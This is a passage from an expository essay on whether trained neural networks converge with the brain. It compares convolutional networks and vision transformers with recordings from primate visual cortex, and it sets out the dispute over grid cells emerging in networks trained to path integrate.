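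In 1958 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, but the cells did not respond to the spots of light they projected. *The life of the cortical column* describes how they had spent hours on one cell when they slid a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument and the cell suddenly fired "like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the edge of the slide, which cast a faint moving line on the cat's retina, and not to the dot.

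Hubel and Wiesel described two types of cell in V1. A *simple cell* responds to an edge at one angle in one place. According to *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1*, researchers can predict its response to a new picture by adding up the effects of light on different parts of its *receptive field*, the region of the scene that can affect it. A *complex cell* also prefers one angle but responds to the edge over a range of positions.

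To explain this, Hubel and Wiesel proposed a one-way wiring scheme. *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* describes the first step, in which a simple cell gets its preferred angle by taking input from several earlier cells whose receptive fields lie in a line. In the second step, a complex cell takes input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle in slightly different places.

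Kunihiko Fukushima turned the scheme into a network, the neocognitron, in 1980. He alternated layers of S-cells, which detected features, with layers of C-cells, which tolerated changes in the features' position, and he named both after Hubel and Wiesel's cells. In the late 1980s Yann LeCun and colleagues trained networks of a similar design to read handwritten digits. They used *backpropagation*, a learning rule that calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the output error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a much larger network of this kind, AlexNet, on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. It won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field switched to convolutional networks.

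### What the design fixes in advance

The operation that gives these networks their name is simple enough to do by hand. Take one row of nine pixels, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright:

$$0\;\;0\;\;0\;\;1\;\;1\;\;1\;\;1\;\;1\;\;1$$

A unit with a *local receptive field* takes input from only a few neighbouring pixels, in this case two. Let its weights be −1 for the left pixel and 1 for the right. Its total is then 1 where dark gives way to bright and 0 where the two pixels match. With *shared weights*, the network applies the same two weights at all eight positions, which gives

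$$0\;\;0\;\;1\;\;0\;\;0\;\;0\;\;0\;\;0$$

This row of outputs is a *feature map*, and it shows where the edge is. If each of the eight units had its own weight for each of the nine pixels, the network would need 72 weights instead of two. For a photograph, the weights form a small square called a filter. A filter with −1s down its left column, 0s down the middle and 1s down the right picks out vertical edges and gives 0 at horizontal ones.

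*Pooling* summarises neighbouring outputs, for instance by keeping only the largest in each group of four. The map above becomes (1, 0). If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the 1 in the map moves too, but the pooled result is still (1, 0). If it moves another pixel, the result becomes (0, 1), so only small shifts leave the result unchanged. Filtering does roughly the job of a simple cell, and pooling roughly that of a complex cell.

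The network then repeats these operations on the pooled maps, which makes it a *hierarchy*. In the example, a unit in the first layer takes in two pixels, a pooled unit takes in five, and a later unit that combines both pooled outputs takes in all nine.

Several similarities to the brain follow from this arithmetic alone. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* notes that AlexNet's convolutional layers preserve the layout of the image and that their receptive fields grow from layer to layer, as in the primate visual system. Both properties are built in, because any network with these parts would have them whatever its weights.

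Convolutional networks are only loosely copied from the visual cortex. The blog post *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) describes shared weights and feature maps as crude approximations of the visual cortex's layout. The brain has no known way to copy the strength of a connection from one place to another, so cells that respond to different parts of a scene must each become tuned to edges independently.

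The design also does not specify the numbers in the filters. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, and they contain random numbers before training.

### Edge detectors that nobody specified

After training, many of these filters are striped patches that respond to edges at particular angles. Neuroscientists already had a formula for patches of this kind, the *Gabor filter*, which describes the preferences of V1 cells fairly well:

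$$g(x,y) = e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2}\,\cos\big(2\pi f(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta)\big)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are distances from the centre of the patch, $f$ sets the spacing of the stripes and $\theta$ sets their angle. The first factor makes the pattern fade with distance from the centre. With $f = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0$, the value is 1 at the centre, −0.61 one step to the right and 0.61 one step up. The filter therefore has a bright vertical stripe with a dark one on each side.

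Training on object labels isn't the only way to get such filters. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a single layer of units on patches of natural photographs without any labels. As Cao and Yamins describe it, the layer had to pass on its input accurately while using as little activity as possible. One version of this objective, called *sparse coding*, is to minimise

$$\Big\|I - \sum_i a_i\phi_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |a_i|$$

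where $I$ is the patch, $\phi_i$ is the pattern that unit $i$ stands for and $a_i$ is the unit's activity. The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch, and the second is the total activity, with $\lambda$ setting its cost. Suppose an outline crosses ten pixels. Units that each stand for one pixel would need ten of their number active to reproduce it, whereas a single unit that stands for a line at that angle could do it alone. Natural scenes are full of outlines, so the training produced units with Gabor-like patterns.

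Nobody put these patterns into either network, so they are good candidates for discovered convergence. Brains and networks both receive images of a world made of solid objects with outlines, but this is a shared environment, as water was for dolphins and ichthyosaurs, and it doesn't supply a ready-made filter. Two quite different objectives led to much the same filters, so the match is weak evidence about which objective V1 serves.

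An early layer of a deep network trained on objects predicts V1 responses better than either the Gabor formula or the sparse-coding model. Cao and Yamins infer from this that V1 is best understood as the front end of a system for tasks such as recognising objects. Their inference assumes that the better prediction comes from the training, not the architecture.

### Predicting neurons in inferior temporal cortex

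Signals from V1 pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where some cells respond to faces or chairs over a range of sizes and positions. No simple formula predicts how these cells respond. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) tested whether networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted these responses better.

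They showed two macaques 5,760 computer-made pictures of objects in eight categories, each for a tenth of a second, and recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The objects varied widely in position, size and angle, and appeared against random backgrounds that gave no clue to the category. They then generated thousands of small convolutional networks that differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the receptive fields. For each network, they measured how well a simple classifier could read the category from its output, and how well a fitted linear mapping from the same output predicted the responses in IT.

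Recognition performance and the ability to predict responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex had a correlation of 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings, and of 0.78 among 2,043 networks from a search for better recognition. The best networks from that search predicted IT responses as well as the best of 1,876 others selected directly for predicting them. The networks selected for predicting IT responses were not as good at recognition as those selected for recognition.

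The team next searched a wider family of deeper, combined networks, using other pictures with different objects and backgrounds. The resulting four-layer network matched human accuracy on the test pictures. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer explained 51.7% in V4, more than either the top or the bottom layer.

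The controls test two other explanations for the network's ability to predict IT responses. The first is that any system that knows the categories would predict IT, because IT cells are partly sensitive to category. Yamins and colleagues tested this with a hypothetical model that always gives the right category. It predicted IT above chance but less well than the network did, and it explained almost nothing in V4. The second is that the borrowed hierarchy is enough by itself. But HMAX, an earlier model with a similar hierarchy of simple and complex cells, predicted IT no better than a model of V2 did. Yamins and colleagues used the recordings to fit only the final linear mapping, so these results are much better evidence of functional similarity than a similar layout is.

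However, this experiment involved less learning than people often assume. In the first set of thousands of networks, the filters held random numbers, and the search adjusted only the settings, including the range from which the numbers were drawn. Selection for the task therefore acted on the architecture, somewhat as evolution acts on the wiring plan of a brain. The correlation still resulted from this selection, but it can't be attributed to what networks learn from photographs.

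Cao and Yamins stress that the best-fitting models came from computer vision researchers who wanted to win contests and cared "not at all about neuroscience". This rules out one kind of built-in resemblance, because such researchers had no reason to adjust their networks to match neural recordings. In the same footnote, Cao and Yamins concede that the models may have been "inspired by people who were inspired decades earlier by neuroscience". This concession deserves more than a footnote, because a network can inherit ideas from neuroscience even if its builder ignores the field. An engineer who has never heard of Hubel and Wiesel still gets local filters and pooling by starting from LeCun's design.

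### Mirror images of faces

A high score for a whole brain area could come from many small similarities, some built in and some not. The origin of a single unusual feature is easier to trace. Macaques have several patches of cortex that specialise in faces. In one of them, AL, cells respond differently to front and side views of a face but almost identically to its left and right profiles, a pattern that nobody designed a network to produce.

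Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, found the same pattern in AlexNet. They showed it objects from nine angles, from one profile to the other, and calculated an index that is high when a layer separates different views but not mirror images. For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the index was below 0.1 in every convolutional layer and jumped above 0.6 in the next layer. It stayed low for fruits and flowers, which have no clear left and right halves. An untrained AlexNet did not show the jump, but the pattern appeared for faces even in networks trained without pictures of faces.

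Their explanation has two steps. First, training on objects that look much the same in a mirror makes the network produce roughly mirrored feature maps for left and right profiles. If a left profile produces the values (3, 1, 0) across one row, the right profile produces roughly (0, 1, 3). This need not happen in a randomly weighted network, since a filter that responds to a nose pointing left may not respond to one pointing right. Second, the next layer combines values from the whole row. If it averages them, both profiles give 1.33, while a front view with the values (1, 4, 1) gives 2, so the layer's output distinguishes front from side but not left from right. When the researchers replaced the learned connections into this layer with plain averaging, the index hardly changed, as the explanation predicts.

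Farzmahdi and colleagues also compared the networks with recordings from macaques. AL matched the layer where the jump occurs better than it matched other layers, and nearly all of the match came from the part of the network's activity that stays the same for mirror images. Nobody planned this specific likeness, and it requires training. But it also requires pooling over the whole map, and the use of pooling goes back to complex cells, so the likeness is only partly discovered.

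It is also uncertain whether the macaque's brain produces the pattern this way. Two earlier models produced it by other means, one with a simpler learning rule and one by learning to reconstruct faces in three dimensions. A network trained only to identify individual faces did not reproduce AL's tuning, which is hard to explain if the face patches exist to identify faces. The explanation does make a testable prediction that regions outside the face patches, at a similar stage of processing, should respond similarly to mirror images of chairs.

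### How much can an untrained network predict?

The most direct way to separate the effects of architecture and training is to test the same network before and after training. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) did this with nine convolutional networks, with 8 to 201 layers, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*. They scanned 24 people looking at 62 pictures and calculated how much activity in human IT differed between the pictures in each of the 1,891 pairs. They did the same for every layer of each network, then checked whether the pairs that produced similar activity in IT also did so in the layer.

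They also tried *fitting* the networks by changing how much each feature counted, so as to match the brain data better, and tested the result on new people and new pictures. On average, the networks explained these shares of the variance that any model could explain:

| | Without fitting | With fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12% | 21% |
| After training | 19% | 48% |

Training added 7 percentage points without fitting and 27 with it. Storrs and colleagues conclude that training gives the networks features that matter in IT, but not in the proportions in which IT uses them. The result may also explain why Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, found that an untrained AlexNet resembled IT more closely than a trained one did. They compared the networks without fitting, and training makes less difference in that comparison.

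Once trained and fitted, the nine networks differed from one another no more than people did. But all nine are convolutional and, like the *Anolis* lizards, started with the same machinery, so they don't count as nine independent arrivals at the same solution. We can't tell from their agreement whether a different kind of network trained on the same task would have reached that solution too.

ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that in 2025 Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner compared untrained convolutional networks, transformers and *fully connected* networks, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. They greatly increased the number of units in the last layer, all with random weights, and fitted linear mappings to recordings from macaques and to human brain scans.

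The convolutional networks improved greatly as they grew wider, and some predicted activity in macaque IT about as well as a trained AlexNet. In human scans, the best of them came close to AlexNet in early visual areas and reached about 70% of its score in higher ones. Untrained transformers and fully connected networks improved only a little, even with as many units.

Random weights can support predictions because a random filter still responds to some local patterns more than to others, and a linear mapping can combine thousands of such responses into useful ones. The predictions got much worse when Kazemian and colleagues scrambled the pixels, so that each filter took in scattered points instead of a local patch, and also when they removed the nonlinear step after the filters.

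The best untrained network was far worse than AlexNet at recognising types of scene. A network can therefore predict IT fairly well without having solved a recognition task, so a good prediction is weaker evidence that the network and the brain share a solution. Part of the likeness was also built in rather than discovered, because engineers borrowed local filters and pooling from the visual cortex, and a network with these features reaches much of AlexNet's score for predicting IT without any training. A likeness that the architecture alone might produce is much weaker evidence of a shared function, and these results make that a real possibility for predictions of IT in macaques.

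However, we can't simply subtract one score from the other and credit training with the remaining 30% in the higher human areas. Two networks with similar scores can predict different parts of the response, and the untrained networks were much wider than AlexNet.

Other studies suggest that the division depends on the area. Farahat (2025) reports that convolutional networks with random weights predict early visual cortex well if they are complex enough, but not late visual cortex. Leutengger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1*, compared several learning rules in identical networks, using scans of only three people, and found that an untrained network fit V1 as well as one trained by backpropagation. If so, a good fit to V1 is weak evidence that V1 is specially adapted to recognising objects, which weakens the support for Cao and Yamins's inference about V1.

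Learning makes a clearer difference in higher areas. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) used an 11-layer network with fixed edge filters, so training could change only how each layer combined the filters' outputs. Without any labels, each layer learned to keep the combinations that varied most from picture to picture. After training on just 1,000 photographs, the network predicted activity in people's high-level visual areas much better than its untrained version did.

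They also asked people which of two groups of pictures belonged with a third. Each group was drawn from pictures that a unit in the network responded to either strongly or weakly. People agreed with the network 87% of the time after it had learned from 10,000 photographs, compared with 68% for the untrained version and 96% for a network trained on the full set of labelled photographs. Much of the effect of training may therefore come from the statistics of natural images rather than from naming objects. Labels did help further in the later layers when the network learned from only 1,000 pictures.

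### Might evolution have converged on the same design?

The part of the likeness that designers built in need not be an accident. Neighbouring points in a scene usually belong to the same object, and an object stays the same when it moves across the field of view. Local filters and pooling suit any visual system in such a world, and evolution may have arrived at them for that reason. In *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary on Kazemian's study, Wang and Ponce (2025) suggest that convolutional networks may reflect the brain's principles of visual processing even before training.

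A search in the opposite direction gives some support for this. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search for convolutional architectures that match the brain even with random weights. The winners matched it better than trained classifiers did, which is expected because the search used brain data to choose them. But architectures chosen for their match to late visual areas also became competitive after ordinary training. If a brain-like wiring plan makes a network a better learner, the plan is probably useful and not just a relic of the brain's history.

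The reply is therefore plausible as a claim about function, but it doesn't show that engineers arrived at the design independently. Evolution may have reached it because the task favored it, but engineers got it from Hubel and Wiesel by way of Fukushima. A copy can share a function with the original, as DQN's replay store may with the hippocampus, without being a separate discovery. To show that the task leads to this design, someone would have to start a search from networks that lack it. The search by Yamins and colleagues didn't do this, because every candidate was already convolutional.

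### Networks with a different design

Vision transformers offer a different test, because their main operation, attention, came from machine translation and not from the visual cortex. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers and uses attention to mix information between them. Any patch can draw on any other from the first layer, so the network has neither the small receptive fields nor the gradual pooling of a convolutional network. It still uses the same weights for every patch and stacks its layers in sequence.

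Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks of several designs and compared them with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. Standard convolutional networks matched the recordings fairly well before any training. Transformers started much lower and needed more data to improve, but reached similar scores with enough data. The content of the training images also mattered, since training on handwritten digits barely improved the match.

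This is stronger evidence of discovered convergence than the agreement among convolutional networks, because the transformers lacked most of the design borrowed from the visual cortex and gained much of their resemblance to it through training. However, ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network that borrows several features from transformers, also had a low match at the start, so a convolutional design doesn't guarantee a good match before training.

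Networks with equal scores can also work differently. Farzmahdi and colleagues tested a vision transformer along with their convolutional networks, and only the transformer did not develop the mirror-image pattern found in AL. A transformer may predict as much of IT as a convolutional network does while missing something that particular cells in IT do. Whether both networks have converged with the brain then depends on whether the claim is about IT as a whole or about those cells.

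### Does better recognition still bring a better match?

Among the networks studied in 2014, those that recognised objects better also predicted IT responses better, but most were poor at recognition by later standards. The relationship has not held among networks that recognise objects well. Storrs and colleagues tested nine networks with error rates from 4.9% to 20.9% on a standard test, and the more accurate ones did not match human IT significantly better.

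Gokce and Schrimpf measured how the match changes with the amount of computation used in training. If $C$ is that amount in units of 10 trillion operations, and a perfect score is 1, their fitted curves are

$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

The second, behavioural score compares the networks' mistakes with those of primates. Raising $C$ from one million to ten million lifts the neural score only from about 0.42 to 0.44, but the behavioural score from about 0.39 to 0.47. On this curve, the neural score stays below 0.48 however much computation goes into training. Training without labels gave the same result.

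The scores already allow for noise in the recordings, so noise alone shouldn't cause the plateau. Past a certain point, networks may get better at labelling photographs by means that brains don't use. Labelling photographs may also be too narrow a task, and the contravariance principle might still hold for one closer to what animals do with their eyes. Current results don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a network's mistakes can become more like those of primates without its internal activity becoming much more similar, so comparing behaviour is a poor substitute for comparing internal activity.

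Most comparisons between networks mix several differences. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* reports an attempt to separate them by training versions of one vision transformer, DINOv3, from scratch without labels. Training made the largest difference. It raised the average correlation between predicted and measured activity across the brain from 0.03 to 0.09, and the correlation in the best-predicted spot reached 0.45. The average reached half its final value after about 2% of the training. Size mattered much less, as going from 21 million weights to 1.1 billion raised the average only from 0.096 to 0.107, mostly through better predictions in areas far from V1.

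Training also aligned the order of the layers with the order of the brain areas. In the trained network, early layers best predicted areas near V1 and late layers best predicted areas further away, with a correlation of about 0.4 between a layer's position and an area's distance from V1. Before training, the correlation was negative. A convolutional network's design can produce such a match, but stacking the layers was not enough in this network.

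To test the effect of the training images, the researchers trained three otherwise identical networks on 10 million images each: ordinary photographs, satellite images, or microscope images of cells. All three came to resemble the brain more, and the ordinary photographs worked best, even for V1. The researchers suggest that ordinary photographs worked best because they resemble what human brains have seen. Some of the advantage might also come from human vision, since people chose what to photograph and how to frame it. Those choices can't explain the gains from the other two sets. Primates didn't evolve to look at cells under a microscope, so those images probably helped because they share simple properties, such as edges, with ordinary scenes.

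## Can a modeller's own choices produce a false convergence, as critics say of grid cells?

Comparing a network before and after training doesn't show which part of the training made it more like the brain. A modeller chooses both the task and the form in which the network must give its answer. That form can produce a brain-like pattern even if the network could do the task just as well without the pattern. Critics say this happened with grid cells, which had looked like a striking example of convergence.

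### Cells that fire on a lattice

A grid cell fires whenever an animal passes through any of a set of places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Each place in the lattice has six nearest neighbours at equal distances. Researchers first reported grid cells in 2005, in the medial entorhinal cortex of rats. This region supplies input to the hippocampus, where *place cells* each fire at one or a few locations.

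Grid cells form groups called *modules*. The cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but the lattices are shifted relative to one another, so together they cover the whole floor. A rodent has only a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next. In a neighbouring layer of the cortex, *conjunctive* cells fire at lattice points only when the animal faces a particular direction.

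Most neuroscientists think that grid cells serve *path integration*, which means keeping track of one's position from one's own movements. Someone who walks three steps east and four steps north in the dark can work out that the starting point is five steps away. At each moment, the calculation is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t\,\Delta t$$

where $x_t$ is the present position, $v_t$ is the velocity and $\Delta t$ is the time that passes.

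In a review of the theories, *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain why a lattice suits this calculation. If each position had its own cell, the active cell and the animal's step would determine which cell should fire next, but the brain would need as many cells as positions. Cells that each fire at several scattered places can distinguish more positions by their combinations, but the brain would have to learn what a step does to each combination. In a module of grid cells, by contrast, a step north always shifts activity from a given cell to the same next cell, wherever the animal is.

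Suppose the positions along a corridor are numbered from 0 to 11, and one module repeats every three steps and another every four. Position 7 activates cell 1 of the first module and cell 3 of the second, the remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and by 4. A step forward activates the next cell in each module, which is cell 2 in the first and cell 0 in the second. Together, the seven cells can distinguish all twelve positions.

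An experiment in mice also provides causal evidence. Removing one type of glutamate receptor from this part of the brain disrupted the grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration.

### Grids in trained networks

In 2018 two groups trained networks to track position from velocity. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks to report coordinates and found that some units fired on lattices or in bands. Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a larger system and reported hexagonal patterns, which they said "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". In The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain*, Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering grid cells, found it striking that a model "coming from a totally different perspective" had ended up with the pattern known from biology.

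The match was poorer than it first appeared. Cueva and Wei's lattices were mostly square. According to a later analysis by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, Banino's units scored no higher for hexagonal symmetry than smoothed random noise. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) presents their theory of when such patterns form, and *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023) develops it.

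They trained networks to output the activity of simulated place cells, and the pattern in the hidden units depended on two choices:

| Each target place cell has | Hidden activity can be negative | Pattern in hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| A wide bump of activity | Yes | Square lattice |
| A bump surrounded by inhibition | Yes | Irregular patches |
| A bump surrounded by inhibition | No | Hexagonal lattice |

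Three quite different architectures gave these same results. Sorscher and colleagues concluded that hexagonal grids arise in networks trained to path integrate under simple and biologically plausible constraints. The ban on negative activity is easy to justify, because real neurons can't have negative firing rates. Most of the later dispute concerns the ring of inhibition in the target, which is harder to justify.

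### More than 11,000 networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete asked how often a network that learns path integration forms grids. Each network received a starting position in a virtual square arena 2.2 metres wide, then a series of velocities. They varied the architecture, the units' nonlinear function, the learning method, the random starting weights and the form of the output.

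The researchers counted a network as successful if its position error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit's *grid score*, a measure of sixfold symmetry, passed a threshold. This standard was generous, since some units pass it without having a repeating pattern. They also concentrated their search around settings that had already produced grids, which should have inflated the count.

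Most of the more than 11,000 networks learned the task, but few formed anything like a grid. What mattered was the training target, the output the network had to match. The team tried five:

- *Cartesian* targets are two coordinates.
- *Polar* targets give a distance and an angle.
- *Gaussian* targets use many output units, each with a preferred spot and a smooth bump of activity around it.
- A *difference of Gaussians* subtracts a wide bump from a narrow one, which leaves a ring of inhibition around the preferred spot.
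- A *difference of softmaxes* does the same, but first scales the activity in each set of bumps to add up to 1.

Networks trained on the first three didn't form lattices. Those trained on a difference of softmaxes did, if the other settings were right. Earlier papers had described their target as a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but their code used a difference of softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as described, no grids appeared. They also tried unequal heights, within the range where the theory allows lattices. Of the 1,086 runs in their densest search, one scored better than the difference-of-softmaxes networks, but two other runs that differed from it only in their random start did not.

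Even the successful networks lacked important properties of grid cells. Nearly all formed a single module, and the width of the target bumps set its spacing. When the researchers varied that width smoothly and treated the resulting spacings as if they were separate modules, neighbouring spacings had ratios closer to 1 than to the 1.4 seen in animals.

Schaeffer and colleagues then made the target more like real place cells, which often fire in several places, over areas of different sizes. They kept the ring of inhibition but gave the output units several bumps of different widths. The networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the grids disappeared.

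### How the target puts the lattice in

The reason lies in which spatial patterns the target contains. Any pattern of activity across a floor is a sum of waves, each made of alternating stripes of high and low activity. A smooth bump of width $\sigma$ that adds up to 1 contains a wave of length $\lambda$ with strength $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2)$. If we ignore the edges of the room, the strength of that wave in a difference of softmaxes is therefore

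$$S(\lambda) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma_E^2/\lambda^2} - e^{-2\pi^2\sigma_I^2/\lambda^2}$$

where $\sigma_E$ is the width of the narrow bump and $\sigma_I$ that of the wide one. For widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, the formula gives:

| Wavelength | Narrow bump | Wide bump | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 cm | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 160 cm | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 80 cm | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 40 cm | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

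Long waves nearly cancel because both bumps contain them in almost equal amounts, and very short waves are weak in both. The difference is greatest at a wavelength of about 80 centimetres. A single bump has no such peak, since its longest waves are always the strongest. Giving the two bumps equal heights doesn't work either, because the wide bump then contains more activity in total, and subtracting it leaves a uniform component much larger than the waves.

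The hidden units must reproduce this target through one layer of weights. A unit whose activity varies at the favoured wavelength accounts for more of the target than any other unit could, so training pushes units towards that wavelength. Doubling both bump widths doubles the favoured wavelength, so the modeller's choice of widths controls the spacing of the grid.

This determines the spacing of the pattern but not its shape, because waves of the favoured length are equally useful in every direction. With wide bumps, the favoured waves are so long that only a few fit in the room. These run parallel to the walls and produce a square lattice. With narrower bumps, waves in many directions fit, and the units learn irregular mixtures of them.

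The ban on negative activity then favours hexagons. Two waves at right angles, each varying between −1 and 1, add up to a square lattice that varies between −2 and 2. Three waves whose directions differ by 60 degrees can add up to a hexagonal lattice that varies between −1.5 and 3. The hexagonal pattern has higher peaks and shallower troughs, so a unit whose activity can't go below zero loses less of it. But Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, found that networks with no negative activity still learned square lattices alongside hexagonal ones.

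None of these steps involves movement. One of the three architectures that Sorscher and colleagues tested was a simple network that received place-cell activity and did no path integration, yet it also formed hexagonal lattices. They acknowledge that the existence of grid cells doesn't by itself imply path integration. The hexagonal pattern in these networks is therefore a built-in resemblance, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, whether or not the person who chose the target foresaw it.

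### The defence

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that hexagonal grids appear robustly where their theory predicts them and not otherwise. If so, the thousands of failures don't count against the theory. But the theory also makes the grids depend on the training target, which supports the critics' main point that learning to path integrate is not enough to produce them.

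In their 2023 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that they objected to targets that yield grids without improving path integration, not to tuning itself. They also disputed how robust the results were. The defenders had varied the bump width only from 11 to 13 centimetres, whereas the critics varied it from 8 to 20 and saw grids vanish, even in networks as large as the defenders'. The defenders had released code that produced square lattices from plain Gaussian targets, but it relied on *dropout*, a training method that randomly silenced half the units. Without dropout, the lattices disappeared and the networks tracked position just as well.

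Dorrell and Whittington consider sensitivity to settings interesting but "clearly not fatal", since the brain could use the settings that work. This is a good reply to the claim that brains can't form grids in this way, but it is less helpful for arguing from the network to the brain. That argument depends on path integration making grids likely. If grids also require particular settings, something besides path integration is needed to explain why the brain has them.

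In their review, Dorrell and Whittington accept two of the critics' objections. Real place cells fit a plain bump better than one with a ring of inhibition, and many more realistic targets don't produce grids in this framework. They allow that the ring could turn out to be a discovery about how grid cells and place cells are connected, but they know of no evidence for this. They also agree that these models produce only one module.

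However, path integration gives the hexagonal units a shared orientation, which the target alone doesn't. Without path integration, models of this kind form two groups of hexagonal units, with lattices rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other. Real modules don't have this split. A shared orientation allows a step to have the same effect everywhere, so the task explains this likeness to real modules.

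It is less clear whether the grid units do the same job as grid cells. Sorscher and colleagues removed the most grid-like units from a trained network and found that it tracked position much worse, while removing the least grid-like ones did little harm. But Dorrell and Whittington cite studies of similar networks in which units that fire in bands do the tracking and the network can path integrate without its grid units. A later analysis suggests that two sets of band units in such networks each track movement along a different direction, and that the target then causes a lattice to form from their activity. In the leading account of the brain, by contrast, conjunctive cells shift activity from one grid cell to the next, and estimates of the connections between real cells match that account. If the band-unit analysis is right, the lattice in those networks resembles the brain's but plays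 a different causal role.

High neural predictivity can't settle the matter. Similar networks had predicted recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as other mice did, despite having few grid cells and only one module. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that they scored well because their activity varied in many independent ways, which gives a linear mapping more to work with. They measured this with the *participation ratio*:

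$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_r \lambda_r)^2}{\sum_r \lambda_r^2}$$

Here $\lambda_r$ is the amount of variation along direction $r$. The ratio is 2 if activity varies equally along two directions and 1 if it varies along only one. Networks with higher ratios predicted the mouse data better, and other groups found the same relationship in vision and hearing.

The defenders' own data support the same conclusion. Sorscher and colleagues built an artificial population of cells from random patterns that matched the recorded cells only in their averages and correlations. This population predicted one rat's cells about as well as another rat's cells did. A model can therefore score high on this measure without any structure beyond those averages and correlations.

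### A better route to several modules

Dorrell and Whittington argue that grid cells do follow from a reasonable set of demands, though path integration is only one of them. The neural code must also distinguish positions accurately and stay within biological limits, such as keeping firing rates low and never negative. How a model measures accuracy is also important.

Many models use what the review calls a *linear* measure, which keeps rewarding a network for separating two positions that it can already tell apart. A *nonlinear* measure stops doing so. One version penalises each pair of positions by

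$$e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the network's activity at the two positions and $\sigma$ sets how much difference is enough. If $\sigma$ is 1, raising $d$ from 0.5 to 1.5 cuts the penalty from 0.88 to 0.32. Raising it from 3 to 4 cuts the penalty by only about 0.01, so a network gains most by working on the positions it still confuses. This favours codes that identify a position by a combination of cells, as several modules do.

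Dorrell and Whittington searched for the best code under each combination of demands, with fewer neurons than positions:

| | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear measure | Place cells with one field | One grid module |
| Nonlinear measure | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several grid modules |

With plenty of neurons, ordinary place cells were best in every case. On this account, grid cells are the best code for an animal that must path integrate with a limited number of cells, not the most efficient code for position in general.

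This is much better evidence of convergence than the earlier networks, because no target contains a preferred wavelength and the grids depend on path integration. Schaeffer and his collaborators have also obtained several modules by training networks without a place-cell target, so the critics and the reviewers now largely agree about what produces grids. But the agreement is less independent than it looks, because Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several properly aligned modules emerge as the best solution. They helped build one, and the other uses the nonlinear measure they had proposed.

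Both models also give the network a separate set of weights for each movement, so they can't show how neurons use velocity signals and can't produce conjunctive cells. No current model of this kind accounts for the lattice, the aligned modules, their different scales and the conjunctive cells together.

### Testing a likeness against the modeller's choices

The grid-cell dispute suggests a way to check other claims of convergence: researchers can vary every choice that the task doesn't dictate and see whether the likeness survives. It isn't always obvious which choices those are. A defender of the grid-cell models might argue, for example, that producing place-cell activity is part of the entorhinal cortex's task. But if changing that training target removes the grids and leaves the position error as low as before, the grids did not arise from the need to track position.

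Researchers should also report how often the feature appears, including the runs in which it didn't, because a match is much less surprising if the search stopped at the first success. The overall frequency can mislead because it depends on which networks are in the sweep. Adding thousands of networks with polar targets would lower the share with grids but provide no new information about the other targets. Reporting the frequency separately for each modelling choice is more informative, and is how Schaeffer and colleagues traced the grids to one target.

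A feature that is rare among models may still be important, because a brain may have constraints that most models lack. It is useful to look for a constraint that makes the feature common and is plausible for reasons unrelated to the feature. The ban on negative activity meets this standard, but the ring of inhibition doesn't, because the main reason to include it is that it produces grids.

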